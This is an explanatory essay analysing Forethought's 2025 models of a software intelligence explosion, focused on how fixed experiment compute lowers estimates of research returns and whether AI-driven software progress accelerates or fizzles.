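# Compute bottlenecks in Forethought's analyses of a software intelligence explosion

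## What the analyses ask and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI abilities that happens because AI systems have taken over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits this feedback loop into three. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chip factories. These loops run at very different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years.

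So the software loop could move most suddenly. It is also probably the first that AI could run without people, since all the work happens on computers. In 2025 Forethought, a research group, published three analyses of whether software progress would keep getting faster or die away if AI systems did all the AI research and nobody added any chips. The main reason to expect it to die away is that researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need chips, and adding AI researchers does not add chips.

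### Hardware, software and effective compute

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain that AI progress has two sources. One is computing power, or "compute", which developers can increase by buying more of it and chip designers can increase by delivering more of it per dollar. For example, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

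The other is software, which here means everything that improves AI other than more computing hardware. This includes the design of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, and fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that adapts a trained model to a role or sharpens a skill). It also includes scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a task in stages) and ways of using extra compute at run time to let a model reason longer before it answers.

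Software improvements can let a model do the same thing with less compute or let it do something new. The distinction isn't sharp, because a developer can trade one for the other. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a given model, the developer can train that model with half the compute or use the saved compute to train a bigger one. Eth and Davidson note that developers generally prefer the bigger model.

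*Effective compute* is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a company trains on the same chips for the same number of weeks as last year, but its software gets four times as much out of each calculation, its effective compute has quadrupled. When the stock of chips stays fixed, all growth in effective compute has to come from more efficient software.

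The numbers get large, so researchers express them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings, and five are a factor of 100,000. Davidson and colleagues equate a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with roughly three orders of magnitude of effective compute.

### AI that does all of AI research

Forethought uses the term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for AI that can do all the work of AI research. This definition is loose, because a company could automate its research by replacing each employee with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones, and the consequences would be very different. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore stipulate that ASARA replaces every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally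 capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This increases the company's research labour 900-fold. A firm with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 AI researchers doing the work of 900,000 people. Since each set of copies matches the person it replaces, the AI researchers' average ability is the same as that of the firm's human researchers.

Davidson and Houlden accept that real systems would be much better than people at some research tasks and worse at others, and say their definition covers any AI that speeds up progress as much as those 30 fast copies would. They chose a mid-range increase in labour because with a weak definition, such as a tenfold increase, the simulated explosion would start slowly and stretch over years, during which real companies would be adding chips that the simulation leaves out. With a very strong definition, such as a 100,000-fold increase,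 much of the explosion would have to be over before the simulation began.

The figure of 900 also roughly fits a hardware calculation, which assumes that the company runs its AI researchers on as much compute as it used to train them, about 10²¹ operations per second, and that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵. If ASARA gets as much research out of each operation as a brain does, that compute is enough for a million human-equivalents, or 1,000 for each of the 1,000 former jobs. This is a toy calculation, and the figure for the brain is very uncertain, but it shows that the stipulated workforce is not far-fetched given the chips a leading company might own.

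In the scenario, the company also uses ASARA internally, and nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or take legal advice. Each doubling of effective compute continues to improve AI by as much as it has in recent years, and the compute available for AI research stays constant from the day ASARA starts work.

That last condition, constant hardware, is an assumption rather than a forecast. In Forethought's March report, Eth and Davidson say that hardware probably would not stay constant, which makes an intelligence explosion of some kind more likely than their analysis of software alone implies. Davidson and Houlden call the assumption conservative for the same reason. Holding hardware constant helps show what software can do by itself. This matters for policy because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking or limiting hardware, and a regulator who tracks only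 chips could miss an explosion driven by software alone.

The scenario is only partly conservative, though. The condition that nobody pauses makes it less conservative, and the condition about effective compute might too. Davidson and Houlden concede that developers, unlike in the past, may come to need a lot of compute just to generate high-quality training data.

### Two uses for the same chips

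In this scenario, the research effort uses chips to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. Every step of an AI researcher's reasoning requires computation, so how many copies can run and how fast they think depend on the chips available to them. Experiments also require computation, because the usual way to test an idea for a better training algorithm is to train a model with it and measure the result.

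Research labour can grow even when hardware is fixed, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when software becomes twice as efficient. Those researchers then improve the software further, which creates a feedback loop. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research labour rises in proportion to the level of software, while compute for experiments stays at the level it had when ASARA started.

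On the first day, the firm with 1,000 researchers has 900 times as much labour as the day before but the same experiment compute, so each unit of labour has one nine-hundredth of the compute that a human researcher used to have. Once software has improved by another factor of ten, that share falls to one nine-thousandth. Most of the extra labour will be waiting for chips unless it can learn a lot more from each experiment or make progress without large experiments.

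Moving chips from the AI researchers to the experiments would not help the company for long. If half the research chips run AI researchers and half run experiments, shutting down all the researchers to free their chips would only double the experiments, whereas the analyses concern improvements by factors of thousands.

That is why experiments are the bottleneck at issue, and from here on "experiment compute" means only the second use. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection plainly in the voice of an imagined sceptic. The sceptic argues that machine learning is an empirical field, in which nobody can work out in advance which ideas will succeed. A company can make its experiments more efficient, but only up to a point, and beyond that point additional AI researchers make no difference. Ideas also get harder to find as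 researchers use up the easy ones, so a company needs more and more experiments just to keep up its pace. On this view, fixed compute would make progress slow down over time as well as limiting its speed.

One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Whether this keeps the feedback loop going depends on whether research is limited by total compute or by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of the largest training runs. People disagree about which of these is the limit.

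Training each new generation of AI also takes chips and several months. Eth and Davidson treat this as a separate obstacle because it affects how long the company must wait for a finished model rather than how many ideas it can test. Davidson and Houlden account for it in a variant of their model.

### The three documents

In Forethought's report of 26 March 2025, Eth and Davidson ask whether full automation of AI research would set off a software intelligence explosion at all. They estimate the returns to research, meaning how much improvement a given increase in research effort produces, by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. They then lower the estimate because compute was also growing quickly in the years they studied, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra experiments that new chips allowed. They conclude that an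 explosion is decently likely under their assumptions, "though we can't be confident either way". They give a probability only in a footnote, and with some reluctance, because they do not want readers to fix on the number.

Davidson returned to the compute problem nine days later in Forethought's April note, dated 4 April 2025 and updated on 18 May. Forethought labels it a rough research note, with methods and conclusions it holds less confidently. The note responds in part to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which had argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop any explosion driven by software alone. It examines substitution, meaning how far extra labour can make up for missing compute. The March report had assumed that, with compute fixed, enough extra labour could raise the pace of progress without limit. Davidson thinks this assumption is probably a little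 too generous, but that there is a good chance the bottleneck takes effect only late in an explosion. By the end of the note, he isn't sure that he and Epoch disagree about the overall conclusion.

The August paper, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, addresses how fast and how large an explosion would be, which the March report left mostly open. Davidson and Houlden build the lowered estimate of returns into a simulation and run it many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Their equations again assume no hard ceiling, an assumption they flag as important, and they refer readers to the April note. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", put little faith in its specific numbers, and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. That warning becomes more important as the mathematics grows more elaborate between March and August, because the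 inputs are still largely guesses.

### What counts as an explosion

The three documents do not all mean the same thing by a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson use the term for software progress that accelerates on fixed hardware, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A "doubling" is any improvement worth as much as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. If each doubling takes longer than the last, they call it a fizzle. Software could still improve quickly for a year or so during a fizzle, though at a steadily falling rate, because ASARA brings a large one-off increase in labour.

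In Forethought's April note, Davidson instead uses a size threshold, counting it as an explosion if effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden set no single threshold. They report how many years of AI progress, at the recent overall rate, the software loop produces in one year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so five orders of magnitude correspond to about five years of progress. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to hardware, software alone would have to advance by about ten years at its own usual rate in less than a year.

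Whether software progress accelerates is a separate question from how much progress occurs in a given time. Suppose effective compute doubles in one week and each later doubling takes 1% longer than the last. This counts as a fizzle, yet seventeen doublings, or just over five orders of magnitude, would take about eighteen weeks, and Davidson's April threshold would be met well within a year. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 1% less time. Progress is accelerating, but after a year effective compute has grown only about fourfold. The probability that software progress will accelerate therefore shouldn't be compared with the probability that it will race ahead by five orders of magnitude as if both were estimates of the same thing.

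## How returns to research decide between acceleration and fizzle

Software progress on fixed chips accelerates if better software adds AI researchers faster than further improvements get harder to find. In their March report, Eth and Davidson use a toy model to work out the threshold for acceleration.

### Counting papers

The toy model starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Each paper makes AI a little more efficient, and after two papers efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before but has only twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes 50% longer and progress fizzles.

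Now suppose the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, each three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas still get harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce grows. The doubling times add up to a finite total of 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so the toy model reaches infinite efficiency by then. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out must slow progress first.

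The dividing line between acceleration and fizzle is where each doubling of efficiency needs twice as many papers as the last, from 2 to 4 to 8. Every doubling then takes two months. Eth and Davidson admit it would be a strange coincidence if real research sat exactly on that line. But they think people might keep it close to the line by restricting AI research when progress feels too fast and lifting the restrictions when it feels too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during COVID.

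### The returns parameter

The three cases correspond to different values of r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Cumulative labour is all the work done so far, so doubling it means doing that much work again.

To find r for the fizzle, suppose that researchers had written one paper before the story begins. The running total is then 1, 3, 9, 27, and software doubles each time the total triples. Doubling the total therefore produces 0.63 of a software doubling (log 2 divided by log 3), so r is 0.63. For the explosion, suppose they had written four papers. The total is then 4, 6, 9, 13.5, and software doubles each time the total rises by half, so r is about 1.7. On the dividing line between the two, r is exactly 1.

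The threshold is r = 1 because AI does the research. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Successive doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

All this assumes that a doubling of cumulative work always produces the same number of software doublings, at least far from any limit. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption partly by arguing that researchers find the easy ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. They also point to other technologies such as solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. In the wider economy, research effort has grown exponentially while income per person has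 grown exponentially at a slower rate.

They concede that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. It is also weak evidence about what happens when compute is fixed, because researchers in the wider economy, like human researchers in AI, got more equipment as their numbers grew. In Forethought's scenario, the number of AIs doing research grows while their equipment stays the same.

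### Adding experiment compute to the equation

In the toy model, more researchers always means proportionally more papers. Davidson and Houlden drop that assumption in August. They start from an equation that economists use for technological progress. Call the level of software S, research labour L and experiment compute C. Then:

growth rate of S = constant × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

The brackets contain the research input, which combines labour and compute. The labour exponent α is the percentage by which this input rises when labour rises by 1%, and the compute exponent is 1 − α. The parallel-work exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

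This way of blending the inputs is the reason the model has no hard ceiling on the pace, though extra labour brings diminishing returns.

Once AI does all the research, L is proportional to S, and the fixed C disappears into the constant at the front. This leaves:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

The pace therefore rises as software improves if λα is greater than β, and falls if λα is less than β. Fixed experiment compute affects the starting pace through the constant. It also affects whether the pace rises or falls, because a larger role for compute means a smaller α.

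Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. With these values, if software doubles, labour doubles too, which by itself would make progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. But ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net factor of about 1.035, so the next doubling takes about 3% less time than the last one.

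The inputs are also imprecise. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about λ. They get α by assuming that half of software progress is due to labour, and they derive β from their values for the other quantities.

### The doubling-time rule

To connect the equation to evidence, Davidson and Houlden rewrite it with two combined parameters, p = λα and r = λα/β. The condition λα > β then becomes r > 1, as in the toy model. Since β equals p/r, the exponent λα − β equals p(1 − 1/r). Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so:

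next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p determines how strongly. The parameter p is also the number of times the pace of progress doubles if research labour suddenly doubles. At the August median of 0.3, doubling labour makes progress only 23% faster.

When p = 1, the August rule becomes the March rule, 2^(1/r − 1). Because λ and α are each at most 1, p = 1 requires both to equal 1, which means that AI researchers never duplicate one another's work and that experiment compute has no effect on the pace. The March rule can therefore account for a compute bottleneck only through the value of r, which is why Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to reflect it.

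The two rules differ substantially. The table compares them at three values of r: one below the threshold, the August median, and one near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, p = 1 | The same, p = 0.3 | Software doublings until the pace doubles or halves, p = 1 | The same, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 | halves after 2.3 | halves after 7.8 |
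| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 | doubles after 6 | doubles after 20 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.87 | doubles after 1.5 | doubles after 5 |

When p is 0.3, software needs 3.3 times as many doublings to produce the same change in pace. At r = 1.2, it has to improve about a millionfold before progress is twice as fast, compared with 64-fold under the March rule.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month, as in the March report's illustration, and r is 3. Under the March rule, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Under the August rule with p = 0.3, they take about 26, 23, 20 and 17 days. If nothing lowered r, infinitely many doublings would occur in less than three months under the March rule and in nearly eight months under the August rule. At r = 1.2, they would take nine months and 29 months, respectively.

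A low p also makes progress slow down more gradually in a fizzle. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 46-fold in a year under the March rule and about 340-fold with p at 0.3. A low p reflects duplicated work and dependence on compute, but it leads to more progress here because the comparison holds r fixed. A lower p then implies a lower β, which means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly. The comparison also starts both cases at the same speed, whereas in practice a low p would reduce the initial jump in speed from ASARA.

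A tighter compute bottleneck means a lower α, with labour mattering less and compute more, and α appears in both p and r. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while λ and β stay at their medians, r falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and progress fizzles instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's simulation draws p and r independently, so it doesn't capture their shared dependence on α. They defend this choice by arguing that the best evidence bears directly on r, through the ratio of the growth rate of software to the growth rate of research effort. If that ratio is 2 and λα turns out to be high, β must be high too.

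The defence works if labour was the only input that grew over the period the evidence covers. But compute also grew, so part of the measured ratio may be due to compute, in which case a smaller α would mean a smaller r.

### Time spent on retraining

The rule also assumes that every software improvement is available immediately. In Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining, training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up. A company can shorten them by using some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of training a better model. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time must halve, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency.

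If the pace would otherwise double after N software doublings, retraining raises that number to N + 1. At r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the number rises from 20 to 21, which hardly matters. Under the March rule with r = 3, it would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, a serious delay. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle to very fast explosions than to the slower ones that Davidson and Houlden consider typical.

### What happens near the limits

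With r fixed above 1, software becomes infinitely good in finite time under either rule. But real software has effective limits. For example, no program will ever make a pocket calculator think as well as a top expert.

Davidson and Houlden therefore subtract a constant amount from r each time software doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits. After half of the doublings needed to reach the limits, r has halved, and doubling cumulative research produces half as many software doublings as it did at the start. As r approaches zero, 1/r and the doubling time grow without bound. At r = 0.1 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about six and a half times as long as the one before.

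Acceleration ends well before that, when r falls to 1. If r declines in a straight line from a starting value r₀, it reaches 1 after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the limits. That fraction is two-thirds for a starting value of 3, but only one-sixth for the median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden's central guess is that the limits lie eleven orders of magnitude beyond the first ASARA, so in the median case progress stops accelerating after a little under two orders of magnitude.

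The median values produce only a very modest acceleration. If the distance to the limits is 44 doublings, as Davidson and Houlden calculate, the pace under this rule peaks at about 16% above its starting level. It falls back to that level by a third of the way to the limits. If r starts at 3 instead, the pace peaks at roughly sixteen times its starting level.

Near the median, whether r starts slightly above or slightly below 1 matters less than one might expect. Either way, the pace of progress stays close to its initial level for several orders of magnitude, so the amount of progress in the first year depends mostly on the initial pace.

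The straight-line decline is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay near their starting value until the last order of magnitude, in which case the pace at r = 1.2 would rise three- or fourfold instead of by 16%. Returns might also collapse much earlier, because many of the remaining improvements need huge experiments that the fixed stock of chips can't support. The compute bottleneck would then appear as a sudden fall in r partway through the explosion, which couldn't be predicted from a measurement of r taken before ASARA.

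### When the stock of chips grows

It's tempting to conclude that adding chips must make sustained acceleration more likely, but steady exponential growth in compute doesn't change the condition.

Part of the reason is that the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software and physical compute. If a company doubles its chips every year, it adds the same amount to the total growth rate every year. Progress is faster than it would be with fixed chips, but adding a constant can't make the growth rate keep rising.

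More chips also speed up software research, since they can run more experiments and more AI researchers. Suppose that r is 0.7, λ is 0.6 and p is 0.3, and that each doubling of chips doubles both experiment compute and the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of chips then makes software progress about 1.5 (2^0.6) times as fast, while each doubling of software slows progress by about 8%. The two effects balance when software doubles 4.7 times for each doubling of chips, and progress moves towards this rate whether it starts out faster or slower. If chips doubled every year, software would settle into doubling about every two and a half months until it neared its limits.

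Chip growth thus turns a fizzle into steady exponential growth, which could be very fast. Lasting acceleration still requires r above 1. If r is above 1, growth never settles at a steady rate, and extra chips only make the explosion arrive sooner.

Davidson and Houlden's variant with growing compute has a similar structure. Compute grows 4,096-fold over five years and then stops growing, and AI's boost to research rises with it from 10% to its full value. The boost multiplies the pace of progress at each step, while the part of the doubling-time rule containing p and r keeps the same form.

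Hardware growth makes an intelligence explosion more likely, as Eth and Davidson remark, but only in some senses. It makes it easier to reach a threshold of size or speed, such as five orders of magnitude in a year. It can also produce lasting acceleration if hardware growth itself accelerates, for instance because AI designs the chips. But steady growth in the number of chips won't make software accelerate indefinitely if r is below 1.

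### Several feedback loops at once

Once AI also speeds up chip design and the rest of the economy, acceleration no longer depends on r for software alone. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) derive a more general condition for an economy with several kinds of research. For each kind, they multiply the share of tasks that AI has automated by that field's r. They add these products together, with extra weight on general technology, and add a term for AI's share of the work of producing goods and services. Growth explodes if the total is greater than 1.

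When AI has automated all of software research and nothing else, the sum contains only software's r, so the condition is the usual r > 1. If AI has automated only 80% of software research, r must exceed 1.25.

With their rounded estimates, the condition is:

software share + 5 × chip-research share + 0.5 × general-technology share + production share > 1

The factor of 5 reflects Moore's law, the decades-long trend of chips holding ever more transistors, which suggests that chip research has had unusually high returns. On these figures, full automation of software research reaches the threshold exactly. Adding 5% automation in each of the other three areas raises the total to about 1.33, mostly because of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the model. In its simulation with full automation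 of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* is a non-technical account based on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden. It gives the software loop, the fastest of the three, roughly a 50% chance of being able to sustain acceleration alone, compared with roughly 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

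The general condition doesn't show how much a shortage of experiment compute matters. In the 2025 version, chips contribute to software research only by running AI workers, so the equation has no separate term for experiments. The 2026 paper finds that its result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This finding gives less support for a software explosion on fixed hardware, where AI already does every research task and chips are the scarce input.

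## How fixed compute lowers the estimate of returns

Nobody has directly measured how much of past software progress came from growth in chips, so any correction to r for fixed compute is an estimate. Eth and Davidson (March) and Davidson and Houlden (August) both start from one measurement of progress in image recognition, then adjust it, partly with data but mostly by judgement.

### The image-recognition estimate

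The measurement comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI. They compare how fast several kinds of software improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew. For computer vision, the field that gets computers to interpret images, they measure improvement by training efficiency. The compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure research effort, they count the researchers who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

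The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors, which gives 1.45. This implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

The main estimate of r uses Bayesian statistics, starting with a very wide range of possible values and narrowing it with data. The median is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. But the only data on efficiency is a single average rate of improvement, so nobody can check whether efficiency rose faster after more people joined the field. The same calculation gives a range of 0.3 to 6 for the parallel-work exponent λ. The range for r is much narrower because r depends only on the ratio of λ to β, and average growth rates can constrain that ratio well even when they barely constrain either number.

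A ratio of average growth rates can be badly wrong as an estimate of r. For Stockfish, a free chess program, Erdil and colleagues had about 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to the detailed data, they got 0.8. For vision, the Bayesian median almost matches the simple ratio, but this is weak evidence that the ratio is right, since both use the same single growth rate.

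Chess is also the only one of the software domains where the input is the number of experiments rather than the number of people, and its r is below 1. I wouldn't apply that estimate to AI research, though, because it describes one chess program, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when developers added a neural network.

Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers can miss other inputs, such as growing compute for experiments. More data might not fix this. In their study of the US economy, researcher numbers and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three for telling λ and β apart. If authors and chips both grow along smooth curves, the data can't show which of them caused the progress.

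The paper also estimates r for three other domains. The median is 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula) and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. Eth and Davidson list these correctly. In an August footnote, Davidson and Houlden omit reinforcement learning and split the satisfiability solvers into two domains, "Boolean satisfiability", with reinforcement learning's 1.6, and "Problem solvers", with 3.5. They also describe all the figures as runtime efficiency, although the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. These errors don't affect their median for r, which they base on the vision estimate alone.

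### The March halving

Eth and Davidson first raise their estimate of r, then lower it to allow for fixed compute. The vision figure covers only training efficiency. Gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply with gains from better training algorithms, so including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new capabilities that efficiency figures miss could plausibly double r again. They also make a very rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, so r would be around 4. Their best guess for r before allowing for fixed compute is roughly 1 to 4.

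Forethought lowers its estimate of returns to roughly 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant. Research would lose the extra experiments that new chips used to allow, and working around the fixed compute could slow it down. Growing hardware also made larger training runs possible, and each new scale brought its own easy discoveries. Those discoveries would stop coming if hardware stopped growing.

Eth and Davidson don't cut their estimate by more than half because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and because researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Prompting and scaffolding also don't need much compute. These are sensible reasons for a moderate cut, but they don't determine its size, and Eth and Davidson offer no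 calculation for the halving.

### The August chain of adjustments

Davidson and Houlden go through the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Multiplier | What supports the size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | | Author counts and one average growth rate |
| Better capabilities | 2.8 | 2 | Toy experiments and studies of human productivity, weighed by judgement |
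| Post-training improvements | 4 | 1.45 | Judgement |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 | 0.75 | Judgement |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | 0.56 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
| Returns worsening by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.7 | An assumed straight-line decline towards a guessed limit |

For the capability step, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as a model trained on the same chips with twice the training efficiency. Half a doubling comes from the model needing about 1.4 times less compute to run, and the rest comes from better work per unit of compute. They estimate a total of about 1.7 doublings from toy machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from human productivity studies, and settle on 2. Neither kind of evidence involves AI systems doing AI research.

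For post-training, they expect large gains from techniques such as fine-tuning and scaffolding but suspect that these techniques run into diminishing returns unless the underlying model also improves. They cite no measurement for the factor of 1.45, but it roughly fits their assumption elsewhere in the paper that post-training shortens the doubling time of training efficiency from eight or nine months to six.

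These two upward steps nearly triple r. Without them, the vision estimate would fall to 0.6 after the two compute steps. Davidson and Houlden seem aware of how much the estimate depends on capabilities, because an appendix estimates r from runtime efficiency alone. They lower 1.4 to about 1, since a gain in training efficiency can bring a smaller gain in runtime efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a trained model. They call this range broadly consistent with their median of 1.2, but only the median includes the cuts for fixed compute. Applying the same two cuts to the range lowers it to between 0.4 and 0.8, at which progress would fizzle out.

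### The two compute steps

The cut from 4 to 3 accounts for experiment compute no longer growing. Davidson and Houlden keep the cut small because they think the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so companies couldn't run more such experiments than before. Davidson and Houlden also say that post-training research depends less on experiments. These points support a smaller cut, but the figure of a quarter is a guess.

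If researchers were finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, progress at a fixed scale should look slower. OpenAI measured how much less compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with Epoch's figure of nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap to OpenAI's fixed performance level and multiply r by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to 1.7.

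The ratio of 9/16 is weak evidence for the effect of fixed compute, because the two studies behind it also differ in period and method. OpenAI's covers 2012 to 2019, and Epoch's runs to 2022. Holding performance fixed also doesn't hold hardware fixed, since the hardware required keeps shrinking. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and say that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster. Measuring at a fixed performance level can also produce fast estimates. Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI found doubling times of four to six months for translation and four months for Go, though over shorter periods and with rougher methods. The ratio is better than nothing, but it could easily be wrong by enough to move r across the threshold.

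The last step, from 1.7 to 1.2, accounts for software getting closer to its limits, not for experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from those limits and will advance three by 2030, so they reduce r by 30%. Yet their simulation puts the limits eleven orders of magnitude beyond ASARA, which would make them about fourteen away today, and r would then fall only to 1.3. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the compute steps.

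### Removing the contribution of past compute growth

Together, the two compute steps multiply r by 0.42. The August equation allows a check on this number that Davidson and Houlden don't make. Write g_S, g_L and g_C for the growth rates of software, labour and compute. In the equation, software grows steadily only if the growth in research input exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding improvements:

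λ × (α × g_L + (1 − α) × g_C) = β × g_S

Someone who counts only researchers estimates r as g_S/g_L. Rearranging the equation shows what that ratio contains:

g_S/g_L = (λ/β) × (α + (1 − α) × g_C/g_L)

With compute fixed, r is λα/β. So the observed ratio is too high whenever compute was growing, and the correction is:

r with fixed compute = observed ratio × α / (α + (1 − α) × g_C/g_L)

Suppose that research labour grows by a factor of 1.6 a year and compute by a factor of 4, following rough figures from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On a logarithmic scale, compute then grows 2.95 times as fast as labour. With α at the August value of 0.5, the correction factor is 1/(1 + 2.95), or about 0.25. This would reduce r from 4 to 1.0 rather than 1.7. Worsening returns would then lower it to 0.7, and progress would fizzle out.

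The growth rates in this calculation describe today's AI companies, but the estimate of r comes from vision papers. The number of vision authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If their compute grew fourfold a year, the correction would be 0.32 and r would be about 0.9. Forethought's correction of 0.42 would require their compute to have grown about 2.4-fold a year. That's possible, since many vision authors were academics without access to a large company's chips, but the vision study has no data on how much compute they used.

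The correction also lowers r more than a reader might expect from an α of 0.5, which points to an ambiguity in the August paper. The correction factor equals labour's share of the past growth in research input. If α is 0.5 and compute grew almost three times as fast as labour, labour accounts for only about a quarter of that growth. But Davidson and Houlden derive α by assuming that labour accounts for half of software progress. Taken literally, that assumption makes the correction factor 0.5, and α would have to be about 0.75 given the same growth rates. The two readings agree only if labour and compute grew equally fast. On the literal reading, r falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1.4, so Forethought's compute steps lower r slightly too much. If α itself is 0.5, they lower it far too little.

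Spending gives another way to estimate α. In a competitive market, an input's exponent should roughly equal its share of the budget, so a company that spends two dollars on research compute for every dollar on researchers would have an α of about a third. If its research staff grows 2.3-fold a year, its compute 3.7-fold and its software efficiency threefold, returns to labour and compute together (λ/β) are just under 1. Once compute stops growing, only labour's part of those returns remains, so r is a third of λ/β, or about 0.3. An estimate that counts only researchers, rather than both inputs, needs more than this threefold cut, because some of the progress it attributes to researchers came from past growth in compute.

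The table applies the formula directly to language models, without the vision data. It uses Greenblatt's growth rates for labour and compute, then applies the August multipliers for capabilities (2) and worsening returns (0.7), so the results are comparable with the August median of 1.2. The middle column uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that training efficiency doubles every six months.

| α | Labour's share of past input growth | r if efficiency grows 3× a year | r if 4× a year | r if 10× a year |
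|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 14% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3/4 | 50% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

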